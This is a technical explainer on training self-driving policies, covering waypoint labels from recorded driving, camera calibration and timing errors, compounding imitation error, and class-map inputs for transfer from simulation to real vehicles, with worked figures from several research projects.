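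Lateral offset is harder to measure on ordinary roads, where lane lines wear away and snow or vehicles ahead can hide them. When only one line is visible, software can estimate the lane's centre from a standard lane width, but if it uses 3.5 metres and the lane is 3 metres wide, the estimate is off by 0.25 metres. Many residential streets have no lane lines, and drivers there move towards the middle when cars are parked along the kerb.

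Most junctions have no true centreline from which to measure lateral offset, because markings usually stop at the edge and two careful drivers may turn left along different curves. A map can store a curve through the junction, but the mapmaker has to choose that curve. Similarly, the offset on a gravel track is defined only once someone has picked a path. On a forest track, trees may also interrupt the RTK fix, so the car can lose its accurate position as well.

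The simplest solution is to drive the route once by hand and use the recorded positions as the reference. This works without a map or markings, even on gravel. If the car uses the same RTK base station on both drives, a constant error in the station's surveyed location cancels out because it shifts both sets of positions equally. Ordinary satellite errors change between drives, so they do not cancel. If they have a standard deviation of 0.89 metres on each drive, the sideways error between the recorded path and the later position has a standard deviation of 1.25 metres.

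A recording covers only the route somebody drove. It also reflects that driver's habits, including any tendency to cut corners, and becomes useless when roadworks close the lane.

### Camera calibration and timing

Small errors in mounting and timing can also shift a waypoint. The figures below are for a point 20 metres ahead and a camera 1.7 metres above the road, the height on the Wisconsin van.

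| Error | Effect on the point |
|---|---|
| Camera points 1 degree too far to one side | Moves 0.35 metres sideways |
| Camera tilt differs by 1 degree from the calibrated value | Appears about 17 or 25 metres ahead |
| Camera height is wrong by 2 centimetres | Appears 0.24 metres too near or too far |
| Heading reading is 0.1 seconds old, on a bend with a radius of 50 metres at 10 metres per second | Moves 0.40 metres sideways |

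The tilt has such a large effect because the camera views the road at a shallow angle. From a height of 1.7 metres, a point 20 metres away is 4.9 degrees below the horizon, so a tilt error of 1 degree is about a fifth of the angle that determines the distance. The car's nose dips when it brakes, which changes the tilt even after a perfect calibration. The projection to a top-down view also assumes flat ground, so it is unreliable near the crest of a hill.

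Huang and colleagues calibrated the van's camera with a printed checkerboard, which took about 15 minutes, and measured the camera's height with a tape measure. Their projection accounts for the camera's height, pitch and roll but not its yaw, so if the camera pointed slightly left or right, the whole map would be rotated too.

Their software also aligns the timestamps of camera images, waypoints and vehicle readings before each decision. Satellite readings often arrive less frequently than a policy needs them. The receiver that Pahk and colleagues used delivers at most 10 positions a second, while the Wisconsin policy makes 20 decisions a second. With such a receiver, a program would have to estimate the position between readings.

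### How real projects obtained their waypoints

The Wisconsin team drove each test route by hand. They list 47 route points from one manual drive of about five minutes. During the trials, a program found the recorded point nearest to the van's satellite position, selected the waypoints that followed and converted them into coordinates centred on the van. The policy is designed to take 15 of these waypoints, 2 metres apart, so they reach 30 metres ahead.

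The quality of these waypoints is unknown. Huang and colleagues describe the van's three lidars, seven cameras and radar, but do not give the accuracy of its satellite positioning. The trials would also have been a weak test of that accuracy, because the sites were straight or gently curved stretches of single-lane road. When the team replayed recorded images through the policy, they gave it waypoints that pointed straight ahead.

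The van also measured its lateral offset separately, using a safety program that estimated the lane centre from the camera-derived map and braked if the van was more than 0.8 metres from it. The team proposes extracting waypoints from the same map when satellite positioning is unavailable. However, the map reaches only about 20 metres ahead, so the program would have to extrapolate the last few waypoints. The map's lane-marking layer also hardly overlapped with the true markings in simulation.

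Steinecker and colleagues had much better measurements because their positioning system used RTK corrections. They tested on the university's closed, fully paved area, and the hand-driven recording supplied both the path and the target speeds. The car deviated from its planned trajectory by up to 18.5 centimetres at the start, then stayed within 10 centimetres of it. These figures come from the car's own positioning system, so they show how well the controller followed the plan but do not include positioning error. Measuring that error would require an independent instrument.

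Many studies avoid this problem by staying in simulation. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained a policy to account for the risks to pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers. The policy receives two waypoints, each with its lateral and longitudinal distance and the curvature and heading of the lane, along with the car's distance from both edges of the road. For the waypoints, the paper states only that "we assume that future waypoints are available", and it also assumes accurate information about other road users. These assumptions are reasonable for a study of decision-making in simulation, even one that replays real traffic, but someone would have to build a source for these inputs before the policy could be used on a real car.

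### When waypoint supervision is available

An ordinary navigation system can supply a sparse route input, but to compute rewards for reinforcement learning on a real car, developers need the lateral offset at every step, with an error well below the 0.8-metre margin. Today they can get this on a test track or a route that somebody has surveyed or driven beforehand, using either RTK with good inertial sensors or lidar matching. A company that runs a fleet in a mapped city can also get it.

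A program can calculate training labels after the drive, so it can use satellite fixes recorded after the car leaves a tunnel to correct the car's estimated positions inside it. This is one reason recorded human driving is a practical source of labels.

Waypoint supervision is most likely to be unavailable for cheap vehicles on arbitrary roads. On a well-marked motorway, one camera can measure the lateral offset, and lane-keeping systems in ordinary cars already rely on this. On an unmarked residential street, a cheap car has no reference path and can't measure its position accurately enough to use one.

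A single surveyed route also provides little variety. The Wisconsin policy's performance collapsed in unseen towns, and there is no reason to expect a policy trained on one real route to generalise better. Covering many kinds of road means surveying or driving all of them and keeping the measurements up to date, whereas a simulator provides the centreline of every new road with no extra work.

### Small research cars

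The difference between the simulator and the real car is greatest for the model cars that many universities use. The simulator for Donkey Car, a hobby kit built around a radio-controlled car, reports the cross-track error at every step, and its standard reward falls as that error grows. The basic physical car has a camera but no sensor that measures this error.

Satellite positioning is unsuitable for small-scale cars, which usually drive indoors and have much smaller margins than full-size cars. At one-tenth scale, a 3.5-metre lane becomes 35 centimetres wide and the margin on each side shrinks from 80 to 8 centimetres. Laboratories can measure the car's position with motion-capture cameras, as Lambertenghi and colleagues did, but the car can then drive only where the cameras can track it.

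Other projects estimate the position in software. Duckietown's *Sim2Real Transfer of Multi-Agent Policies for Self-Driving* describes policies for small robot cars on a miniature town layout, with a separate pose-estimation step in the training loop. A car can also detect the lane with its own camera, but a detector trained on simulated images has its own sim-to-real gap. Stuhr (2023), in *Towards Unsupervised Representation Learning*, presents CARLANE, a benchmark for adapting lane detectors from simulation to real images. The benchmark includes a model vehicle.

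A policy that takes only camera images can drive the physical car without a measurement of cross-track error, because training uses that error only to calculate the reward. But a team can't continue reinforcement learning on the physical car with the same reward, because the car can't calculate it without that measurement.

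## What recorded human driving supplies as waypoint labels

If a car records its own motion, developers can obtain waypoint labels without surveying the road. For each moment in the recording, they use the path the driver then took as the correct answer. Most policies that learn from real driving get their labels this way, which is known as hindsight labelling.

### From a recording to a label

The procedure has five steps:

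1. A person drives a car that stores its camera images and its motion.
2. A program picks one moment in the recording and notes the car's position, (X₀, Y₀), and its heading, ψ.
3. The program looks up the car's positions (X, Y) at fixed intervals over the next few seconds.
4. It converts each position into coordinates centred on the car at the chosen moment: forward = (X − X₀) cos ψ + (Y − Y₀) sin ψ, and left = −(X − X₀) sin ψ + (Y − Y₀) cos ψ.
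5. The policy receives the images up to the chosen moment and predicts waypoints, and training adjusts the network to bring them closer to the converted positions.

The program then moves forward a fraction of a second and repeats the steps. The leftward distance comes from the lateral offset formula, with the car's earlier pose in place of the lane's. Suppose the car is at (100, 50) metres, pointing 30 degrees to the left of the x axis, and two seconds later it is at (117, 61). The label for two seconds ahead is 20.2 metres forward and 1.0 metre to the left. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which presents a driving model that also writes out its reasoning, uses 64 such points per moment, 0.1 seconds apart, each with a heading.

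The labels depend only on how the car moved over a few seconds, so they require no map, and an error that stays constant over that time cancels out. If satellite positioning places the car 5 metres too far east throughout, the label does not change. A program can also compute the labels without satellites by setting the starting position and heading to zero and adding up the readings of the wheel-speed and rotation sensors. If the rotation sensor reads 0.1 degrees per second too high, a car at 10 metres per second appears 3.5 centimetres out of place after 2 seconds and 36 centimetres after 6.4 seconds.

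Random noise causes more trouble than constant errors. If each recorded position has an independent error of 2 centimetres, the speed calculated from two positions 0.1 seconds apart is off by about 0.28 metres per second. The acceleration calculated from three positions is off by about 4.9 metres per second squared, as much as firm braking. NVIDIA's team found that training on raw positions often made learning less stable. They therefore convert the recorded path into a sequence of accelerations and curvatures, 128 numbers in all, using a least-squares fit that penalises large values to smooth out the noise. The model learns to predict these numbers, and a simple motion formula converts its predictions back into waypoints.

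### How much recorded driving there is

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), a training recipe from the autonomous-driving research group KE:SAI, uses about 1,800 hours of public recordings. About 1,650 hours come from the Physical AI AV dataset, 124 from nuPlan and 7 from scenes made for the AlpaSim simulator. Sampled ten times per second, the recordings provide about 64 million labelled moments, although neighbouring ones are nearly identical. According to KE:SAI, NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1 on 80,000 curated hours, about 44 times as much, probably selected from more than a million hours of driving. NVIDIA released the model but not these recordings.

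Waypoint supervision from real roads is therefore available to organisations with recording fleets. For imitation learning, it is also available to anyone who can download a public dataset, provided the cameras on their own car are similar enough to those that recorded it.

DAVE, a 50-centimetre robot car that the US defence research agency DARPA funded in 2003, learned from the steering commands of a person with a remote control. Using steering commands as labels requires no position measurement, which removes one obstacle for small research cars. DAVE drove poorly by later standards, crashing about every 20 metres in complex surroundings.

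Recordings are less useful for reinforcement learning on a physical car, which still needs a measured lateral offset during every new drive.

### One driver, one path

A recorded path can differ from the lane centre because drivers cut corners and sometimes move over on purpose. NVIDIA's annotators have separate categories for shifting within the lane to leave more room beside an obstacle and for briefly crossing the line to get around one. A label from such a moment is good guidance for driving but a poor measurement of the lane centre. When NVIDIA built an early simulator from recorded videos, its engineers marked the lane centre by hand in every frame because they could not assume the driver had been in the middle.

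The recording also contains only one choice where several may have been right, as KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) points out. This affects training if the loss is the squared distance from the label. Suppose half the drivers at a fork pass 3 metres to the left of its middle and half pass 3 metres to the right. Always predicting the left branch gives an average squared error of 18, while predicting the middle, where nobody drove, gives 9, so training favours the middle.

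KE:SAI avoids averaging the possible paths by using a diffusion planner, which starts from random numbers and turns them step by step into a path. Different starting numbers can lead to different branches, so the planner can learn both and follow one. The Alpamayo model uses a similar method. The choice of training loss can prevent averaging, but it can't identify which unrecorded choices would also have been safe. For the same reason, distance from the recorded path is a questionable test score.

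Recordings contain few near-accidents, and better drivers have fewer of them. Most of the data is steady driving on straight roads. Tampuu and colleagues describe a 2019 remedy by Hawke and colleagues, who sorted the recorded moments into bins by steering angle and weighted each moment by the width of its bin divided by the number of moments in it. If a 2-degree bin around straight ahead holds 8,000 moments and a 20-degree bin of sharp turns holds 200, each sharp turn counts 400 times as much. Hawke's team did the same for speed and reported that they then needed no artificial images. But reweighting cannot help with an emergency that no car recorded. In a September 2026 lecture listed in KE:SAI's *Talks*, Andreas Geiger argued that imitation of real driving cannot cover rare events, no matter how much data a team collects on an academic budget.

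Recordings also reflect where and when the fleet drove. NVIDIA's 2016 training data consisted of 72 hours of driving, most of it in central New Jersey. For a later demonstration at the 2017 Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas, the company added recordings from the demonstration course. It had been raining, and the car drove worse once the sun came out. When the organisers changed the fences and banners around the course, the car failed to stay in its lane. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the team fixed both problems by recording more data on site and retraining. Doing this for every street in a country would be harder.

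### States that no driver entered

Most seriously, recorded human driving lacks waypoint labels for positions away from the drivers' paths. A policy trained by imitation needs these labels to correct the small errors that build up as it drives.

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved that the total error from this build-up grows, at worst, with the square of the number of decisions. Suppose a drive consists of T decisions, and a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each one while it is in the kind of situation the expert encountered. If mistakes had no lasting effect, the policy would make εT of them on average. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the car into an unfamiliar situation, and every later decision is wrong too. A first mistake at decision t then leads to T − t + 1 wrong decisions, and averaging over when the first mistake might happen gives about εT²/2 for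 the whole drive. Ross and Bagnell's theorem sets the upper limit at εT².

If a policy makes one mistake per 10,000 decisions and a one-minute drive takes 1,200 decisions, εT is 0.12 and εT²/2 is 72. Real driving usually falls between the two because many small errors are easy to correct, but only if the policy has learned how to correct them.

Developers could ask drivers to swerve so that the recordings include corrections. In their survey, Tampuu and colleagues describe a version in which a program adds noise to the steering while a person drives. The car drifts, the person corrects it, and only the person's corrections become labels. They warn that this may be too dangerous on real roads.

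Another option is to invent the missing situations afterwards. This is fairly easy when the policy's input is a top-down drawing of the scene, because a program can redraw it with the car moved to one side. ChauffeurNet (2018) shifted the car's position in such drawings and fitted a smooth path back to the original path as the new label. Camera images are harder to change, but teams can now reconstruct a recorded street in three dimensions and render it from other positions. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) replaces the human labels altogether with those of a teacher policy that learned by driving in simulation.

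### NVIDIA's side cameras

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2016) describes a simpler method for camera images. The car had three cameras behind the windscreen, one in the centre and one on each side. The left camera's image looks roughly like what the centre camera would see if the car had drifted left. Training on that image with a label that steers right teaches the network to return to the lane. Pomerleau had already used artificially shifted images for ALVINN in the late 1980s.

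The team simulated additional camera positions by transforming the nearest camera's image. Doing this correctly requires the distance to everything in view, so they assumed that the road is flat and that everything above the horizon is infinitely far away. On a flat road, moving a camera at height h sideways by d metres shifts each road pixel sideways by d/h times its number of rows below the horizon. For a camera 1.5 metres up and a shift of 0.5 metres, a pixel 60 rows below the horizon moves by 20 pixels, and one 6 rows below moves by 2. The assumption distorts anything that stands above the road. For example, a lamp post appears to lean because its base moves while its top stays in place.

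Each transformed image also needs a new label. NVIDIA's label was the curvature of the car's path, 1/r, where r is the turning radius. For transformed images, the team changed it to a value that would bring the car back to the desired position and direction within two seconds. The paper does not give the formula, but a smooth cubic curve is one way to meet this condition. If the car is d metres to the left of its proper path with a heading error of φ radians, also to the left, the change in curvature at the start of such a curve is approximately

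Δκ = −6d/L² − 4φ/L

Here L is the distance the car covers in two seconds, and a negative correction means steering right. At 10 metres per second, L is 20 metres. A car half a metre to the left that points straight ahead then needs a correction of −0.0075 per metre, which on a straight road is a right-hand curve with a radius of 133 metres. At 20 metres per second, the correction is a quarter as large. NVIDIA's network received only the image, not the speed, so the same view could have a different label depending on how fast the car was going.

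The second term of the formula, for heading error, turned out to be essential. Before the team had a car that a computer could steer, they tested the network on a small wheeled robot on a path near their office. It drove for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. The engineers suspected that the network had learned to recover from sideways shifts but not from pointing in the wrong direction. They added rotated views with matching steering labels, making the views by sliding the whole image left or right, and the robot could then follow the path. The team didn't measure a success rate, but the training data included shifted views both times, so the missing rotations were the likely cause of the drift.

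For the final network, the team drew the shifts and rotations at random from a normal distribution with twice the standard deviation measured in human drivers. On a typical drive on local roads, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. If each intervention takes six seconds, as the team assumed in its simulator, the car needed about one intervention every five minutes. By 2020, a later version drove about 500 kilometres on motorways between interventions, but it also had far more training data, so that result can't be due to the side cameras alone.

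Simulators do not need the flat-road approximation because they can place a camera anywhere. *A Photo-Realistic Simulator for Computer Vision Applications* (Müller, Casser and colleagues, 2017) reports that a purely visual driving network, trained on simulated images with waypoint labels from the simulator, overfitted and failed without additional shifted views. The problem therefore comes from the choice of viewpoints and affects training with perfect simulated labels as much as training with recorded ones.

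### Copying the speed and following target points

Some recorded cues predict the label very well without being a reason for it. A policy that relies on such a cue, called a shortcut, scores well in training and fails when the cue is wrong. KE:SAI focuses on two shortcuts, the car's current speed and the target points.

Because most driving is steady, a policy that ignores the road and predicts that the car will continue at its current speed is right most of the time. When the car ahead slows down and the human driver brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the constant-speed prediction is 6 metres too far ahead after two seconds. But if such moments make up one in 200 training examples, this mistake adds only 3 centimetres to the average error at two seconds, so training does little to correct it. On the road, the policy brakes too late. Researchers call this the copycat or inertia problem.

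The target points are a sparse route input, and KE:SAI's policy can receive three, at 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the intended route. A car at 10 metres per second covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds, so a 6.4-second label extends past the first two points. A network can get most of the label right by drawing a line through the points, which is much easier than interpreting an image. It then steers towards the points even when one is off the road, which could easily happen on a real car with noisy satellite positioning.

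### KE:SAI's three training stages

KE:SAI's recipe withholds both cues until the network has learned to work without them. The policy uses one front camera, with the current image and one from a second earlier, and has 68 million parameters. Each stage starts from the weights of the one before:

| Stage | What the network learns | Speed | Target points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | To recognise the scene, by labelling a top-down map and drawing boxes around objects | No | No |
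| Midtraining | To predict the driver's path | Yes | No |
| Posttraining | To follow a route as well, with the image-processing part frozen | Yes | Yes, but mostly dropped |

The diffusion planner matters most in midtraining. Without target points, the policy cannot determine which branch of a fork the driver intended to take, so it has to learn that several paths are possible. The earlier image helps with the speed shortcut because a single image does not show motion. A policy that receives only one image has to infer how the scene is changing from the car's own speed.

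In posttraining, the program drops each of the three target points with a probability of 91%. All three are missing in about 75% of examples (0.91³), so the planner must rely on the images. About 22% of examples contain exactly one point, and fewer than one in a thousand contain all three. The points remain useful at a fork, where the image alone cannot determine which branch to take, but the policy can't depend on them elsewhere.

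KE:SAI reports that adding target points only in the last stage works better than giving them to the planner from the start with the same amount of computing. Full training takes less than a day on eight graphics processors. The resulting policy scores higher than Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim. It is also on par with the best published policies trained only by imitation on six benchmarks, using the same weights for all six.

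The comparison with Alpamayo suggests that a careful recipe can make up for having much less data, at least on benchmarks. It does not isolate the effect of the three stages, because the two systems also differ in design and training data. KE:SAI's policy may have had an advantage in AlpaSim because it was trained on 7 hours of scenes from that simulator, and so on images in the same style.

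## Training on segmentation images and bird's-eye-view maps

A policy that learns from recorded driving trains on real camera images, while one that learns in a simulator trains on rendered images, which differ from real ones in many small ways. One remedy is to have a separate network label every pixel with a class such as road or vehicle (semantic segmentation) and give the policy only the resulting map. The simulator's images then don't have to look real, as long as a rendered street and a real street produce the same map.

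### What a class map keeps

An ordinary colour image uses 24 bits per pixel, while a map that only separates road from everything else uses one. A segmentation network that works well removes the colour of the asphalt, the texture of walls, shadows and the effects of rain or low sun.

A segmentation map still shows the edges of the road and the outline of anything that covers it, so a parked car appears as a gap in the road surface. The map also depends on the camera's position, because the road's edges converge at a different angle when the camera is 0.5 metres above the ground than at 1.5 metres. The policy receives every mistake the segmentation network makes, such as a dark shadow labelled as an obstacle.

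A bird's-eye-view map shows the same classes from above. This removes most of the effect of the camera's position, but to make the map, a program has to work out how far away each pixel is.

### A model truck that learned from road masks

Müller, Koltun and colleagues (2018), in *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction*, used class maps to move a policy from CARLA to a physical vehicle, a radio-controlled truck at one-fifth scale. Their system has three parts:

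1. A segmentation network turns a camera image of 200 by 88 pixels into a mask with two classes, road and not road.
2. The policy receives the mask and a command (left, straight or right at the next junction). It outputs two waypoints, 5 and 20 metres from the vehicle. The distances are fixed, so the policy predicts only the two angles.
3. A conventional controller steers towards the nearer waypoint.

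The farther waypoint, at 20 metres, was meant to help with longer manoeuvres, such as slowing down before a turn. But the truck's speed readings were unreliable, so the team drove the truck at a constant speed of about 3 metres per second, and this waypoint had no effect on its motion.

The policy learned by imitation from 28 hours of driving in CARLA's Town 1, in clear daylight and without other traffic. The expert was a program that read the exact map and car position from the simulator. The team started the car at random places within the lane and added noise to the controls in about a fifth of the data, so the recordings include the expert's corrections. They also varied the camera, using seven fields of view, three heights and three tilts. They report that the policy overfits to one camera without this variation.

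The team passed the simulated images through the same segmentation network that the truck would use and trained the policy on its imperfect output, rather than on CARLA's perfect masks. The policy could then learn to drive despite ragged edges and missing patches of road. The network had to work on both simulated and real images, and the team tested several. The scores below are the mean overlap between predicted and true labels, in per cent. The overlap for each class is the number of pixels that have that class in both the predicted and true labels, divided by the number that have it in at least one.

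| Images that trained the segmentation network | Simulated test images | Real test images |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 97.5 | 56.7 |
| 70 real images that the team labelled | 70.1 | 77.4 |
| Cityscapes, a public set of real street images | 92.2 | 87.4 |

The network trained in CARLA was nearly perfect there but poor on real images. The one trained on Cityscapes worked on both simulated and real images, although the real test set had only 36 images. Müller and colleagues did not compare their policy with one trained on perfect masks, so their experiments do not show how much the noisy masks helped.

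They did compare four combinations of input and output in simulation. All four policies trained in Town 1 in clear weather.

| Input | Output | In a new town | In new weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image | Steering and throttle | A quarter of its success rate in the training town | Completed no episode |
| Camera image | Waypoints | About twice the success rate of the policy above | Completed no episode |
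| Class map | Steering and throttle | Weak | Completed some episodes |
| Class map | Waypoints | Best of the four | Best of the four |

The improvement in new weather comes from the class map. Waypoint outputs seem to help in new towns. They also help the truck because it responds to steering and throttle differently from the simulated car.

On real roads, the team started the truck from 11 positions and counted how often it reached the end of the street, 10 to 50 metres away. The best policy that used camera images succeeded in 3 of 11 trials, and the policy with class maps and waypoints succeeded in 9. When the team also varied the brightness, colour and noise of the training images before segmentation, that policy succeeded in all 11. The improvement from 3 to 9 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the improvement from 9 to 11 easily could be.

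The team then tested this last version on three longer routes totalling 2.8 kilometres, while a person sent turn commands by remote control. It missed 4 of 23 turns on the first attempt and made all of them on the second. It had ten mild infractions, such as scraping the kerb, and one serious one, when it got stuck with two wheels on the kerb.

These results cover road following and turning at running speed. The mask contains no lane markings, traffic lights or signs, so the policy could not have kept to a lane or stopped at a red light.

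### Learning the class map from simulation alone

Müller's team relied on thousands of real images that people had labelled, but *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Seg* (Xie et al., 2022) used no real images. Its system, Sim2Seg, is for off-road driving, which has fewer labelled images than city driving.

The team built a meadow, a forested valley and a canyon in the Unity game engine, and collected 200,000 pairs of rendered images and true class maps in each. They randomised the textures, the colour and direction of the light, and the camera's position and field of view. They then trained a network to turn the images into maps with six classes: trees and bushes, ground, sky, rocks, road, and logs. A network that can handle such large variations may also handle the difference between rendered and real images.

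The driving policy, trained by reinforcement learning, receives the class map, its recent path and a goal position, and outputs five pairs of steering and acceleration values. A program converts these into a short path for a conventional controller to follow. Training took 48 hours on one graphics processor.

Most of the evaluation is open loop. The team recorded a person driving a Polaris RZR, an off-road passenger vehicle, at two sites in California, then compared the policy's planned paths with the driver's. The baselines were a policy trained directly on the randomised images, without class maps, and a conventional software stack that used lidar.

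| Method | Path error, Arroyo Seco | Path error, Helendale | Angle error, Arroyo Seco | Angle error, Helendale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sim2Seg | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Randomised images only | 0.95 | 1.55 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Conventional software with lidar | 0.81 | 2.50 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

The class map roughly halved both errors compared with randomised images alone. So and colleagues conclude that Sim2Seg performs as well as the conventional software, which took thousands of hours of engineering. The results in their table are more mixed, because the conventional software had a larger path error than Sim2Seg but matched the driver's direction better.

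In each test, the policy's goal was a position the human driver reached a few seconds later, so it lay on the path used to score the policy. This makes the errors smaller than they would be with an ordinary route, but it does not explain why the policy did better than the randomised-image policy, which was given the same goals.

For closed-loop driving, the team reports only qualitative trials at Arroyo Seco and gives no success rate. In one trial, the vehicle steered around a rock. The network sometimes mistook shadows for objects and had trouble with small shrubs that barely stood out from the ground. The policy was trained for distances of up to 20 metres, which is short for fast driving.

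### From a camera image to a top-down map

The systems above use class maps from the camera's viewpoint. The simplest way to get a bird's-eye-view map from one camera is inverse perspective mapping, which assumes that everything in the image lies on flat ground.

Each pixel could show any point along a ray from the camera, but if the point is on flat ground, there is only one possibility. For a camera at height h, a ray that points θ degrees below the horizon meets the ground at a horizontal distance of h / tan θ. *A Sim2Real Deep Learning Approach for the Transformation of Images* (Reiher, Lampe and Eckstein, 2020) gives the general form. A 3 × 4 matrix maps positions in the world to pixels, and it cannot be inverted because it loses the distance along the ray. Fixing the height of every point reduces it to a 3 × 3 matrix that can be inverted.

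The method makes large errors when a point is not on the assumed plane. A point at distance X and height z appears at

X′ = X × h / (h − z)

The camera on the Wisconsin van is 1.7 metres above the road. If the road 20 metres ahead has risen by 0.35 metres, it appears 25 metres ahead in the bird's-eye view. Sideways distances stretch by the same factor, so a 3.5-metre lane looks 4.4 metres wide. If the road dips by 0.35 metres, it appears 17 metres ahead. Objects standing on the road are distorted more. The roof of a 1.5-metre-tall car 10 metres ahead appears 85 metres away, so the car becomes a long smear pointing away from the camera.

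Reiher's team corrected this with a neural network. They rendered about 33,000 scenes, each with class maps from four cameras and a true top-down class map from a virtual drone. Since the network takes class maps as input, it can train on simulated data alone and then use the output of any segmentation network on a real car. On simulated test scenes, inverse perspective mapping had a mean overlap of 30% with the true map, and the team's best network reached 72%. The network also marks the areas that objects hide from every camera. But the test scenes used the same roads and buildings as the training scenes, and the team judged the results on real images only by eye.

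### The Wisconsin observation bridge

Huang and colleagues kept the simpler method in what they call a geometric observation bridge, which turns images from the van's front camera into class maps:

1. SegFormer-B0, a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, labels the image. A separate filter picks out lane markings within the road by their colour.
2. Inverse perspective mapping projects the labels onto the ground. For vehicles, the program projects only the bottom centre of each detection, where the vehicle touches the road, which avoids the smear.
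3. The program writes the result into a grid of 192 × 192 cells with 14 channels, one for each class, in the format of CARLA's exact map.

Segmentation and mapping, including image preparation, take about 25 milliseconds on the van's computer, half of the time available for each decision.

The policy first trained for about a million steps on exact maps, using its new curvature and speed outputs. It then trained for another 500,000 steps on maps that the bridge produced from camera images rendered in CARLA. Like Müller's team, Huang and colleagues used the same segmentation network in simulation and on the vehicle, so the policy trained on maps containing that network's errors before it drove on a road.

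The second phase did not recover the performance achieved with exact maps. The team trained three policies with different rewards using the same procedure. Their average driving distance on the test routes fell by 15%, 31% and 45% from the end of the first phase to the end of the second.

The camera-derived maps are poor. On 200 pairs of camera-derived and exact maps from CARLA, the road channel had an overlap of 0.35. The bridge found 79% of the true road within the camera's view (recall 0.79), but 58% of the cells it labelled as road were something else (precision 0.42). It marked 51% of all cells as road, when only 31% were.

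An overlap of 0.35 is low. A map that labelled every cell as road would have an overlap of about 0.31, because 31% of the cells are road. The bridge has higher precision than such a map, but its own map is far from an accurate outline of the road.

The overlap in the lane, vehicle, pedestrian and traffic-light channels is below 0.01. The vehicle channel may still be useful, because a car 1.8 metres wide that appears 2 metres too far to one side has no overlap with its true position, yet the policy can still learn that something is ahead. The lane channel is less useful because it is nearly empty. The bridge marks 0.2% of the cells as lane markings, compared with 3.1% in the exact map.

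### What the policy can use when the map is nearly empty

The Wisconsin policy also receives the car's speed, steering and throttle, and its route waypoints. In CARLA, the route follows the lane centres, so the policy could stay in its lane by steering towards the waypoints, without using the map. The map would matter mainly for other road users and traffic lights, and its channels for these have the lowest quality.

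The failures fit this explanation. Of 90 test episodes with camera-derived maps, 30 for each of the three policies, 41 ended with a red-light violation and 29 with a collision. No episode ended because the car left its lane.

Huang and colleagues think the policy tolerates the poor maps because it has trained on them and because they change little from one frame to the next. In recordings from the van, the road area in consecutive frames overlapped by 94% on average. This stability is useful for smooth steering, but it does not show that the maps are right, since a wrong map that never changed would overlap by 100%.

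The team also replayed recorded images through the policy. When a pedestrian was near a stop sign, the policy's desired speed fell from 32.4 to 30.0 kilometres per hour. This reaction is small, and the map may not have caused all of it, because the policy also received the van's actual speed in each frame.

Testing the policy with a blank map would directly measure how much it uses the map. If the success rate stayed the same, the policy would be following its waypoints without using the map. Huang and colleagues do not report such a test. In their low-speed trials on the real van, the policy usually passed parked obstacles and stopped for pedestrians, which suggests that it uses some information about objects.

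### MILER: training without any images

A simulator doesn't need to render images if the policy only receives class maps. Steinecker and colleagues skipped rendering in MILER, their September 2026 system for rough terrain. Its simulator stores the world as a grid of classes and copies the part around the car into the policy's input.

The grid has four classes: drivable (paved road and gravel), semi-drivable (grass), non-drivable (obstacles and parked vehicles) and unknown. The team generated the maps automatically with Perlin noise, a method for making smooth random patterns. They overlaid several layers of noise at different scales and assigned ranges of the resulting values to the classes. This produced 3,800 maps of 500 by 500 metres, which together cover about 950 square kilometres.

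Routes were just as easy to generate. A program scatters points over the passable areas of a map, connects pairs that have a clear straight line between them, and searches for a path through the resulting network. The smoothed path serves as both the route input and the reference for the reward. It is only a rough guide, and the car has to leave it to avoid obstacles.

The policy receives:

- a circular top-down map, cut from a square 60 metres wide with cells of 25 centimetres, with the route drawn in as an extra channel
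- 80 waypoints, as in the team's earlier path follower, and the distance to the end of the route
- the car's speed, acceleration, steering angle and steering rate
- its own previous action and a target speed

The policy learns what the classes mean from the reward. For example, the safe speed falls to 1.5 metres per second when there is only grass under the car, and the policy loses reward if it goes faster. Training took a billion steps, or about 68 hours on one graphics processor.

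On the real vehicles, a network called BEVFusion combines camera images and lidar measurements into a map with the same classes. Lidar measures distance directly, so the method does not depend on flat ground. The real car then follows a virtual car that the policy drives, as a later section explains.

Steinecker and colleagues tested one policy on two vehicles weighing 1.8 and 2.5 tonnes. The 3-kilometre track includes hairpin bends, construction barriers, trees, containers, tall grass and gravel. Each vehicle was supposed to drive it three times in a row. Together they covered 17.3 kilometres without human intervention, at an average speed of about 16 kilometres per hour and a top speed of 33.6.

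The total is 17.3 kilometres instead of 18 because the heavier vehicle stopped, safely, on its last lap. It had passed through a narrow gap on the second lap, but on the third the map showed the gap as too small. That vehicle drove in the evening in rain, while the other drove in dry daylight, and the team thinks the rain and darkness made BEVFusion label too much as obstacles. Class maps are supposed to remove the effects of weather, but here the weather seems to have affected them through segmentation errors.

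The cars had no interventions in 17.3 kilometres, but the true rate could be as high as about one every 6 kilometres. The evidence is weaker still because the cars drove the same track repeatedly.

A second experiment measured the effect of perception more directly. Both vehicles drove a simpler paved track without obstacles, first with BEVFusion's maps and then with maps taken from a high-definition map, which gave both the same input at the same place. With BEVFusion, their paths differed by 12.4 centimetres on average and their speeds by 0.32 metres per second. With identical maps, the differences fell to 7.8 centimetres and 0.15 metres per second. Perception thus caused over a third of the path difference and about half of the speed difference.

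The short range of the map limits the car's speed. Under the policy's braking limits, the car needs 21.4 metres to stop from 30 kilometres per hour and 28.4 metres from 35. The map reaches less than 30 metres in any direction, so a faster car might not be able to stop for an obstacle at the edge of the map. In training, the policy did not go much faster even when its target speed was above 40 kilometres per hour.

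MILER's simulator also has no other road users, and the policy receives a single map at a time, which cannot show whether an object is moving. The team chose a single map to avoid inconsistencies between successive maps. Even after a billion steps, the policy did not learn to swing wide before a hairpin bend as a human driver would.

### Objections and replies

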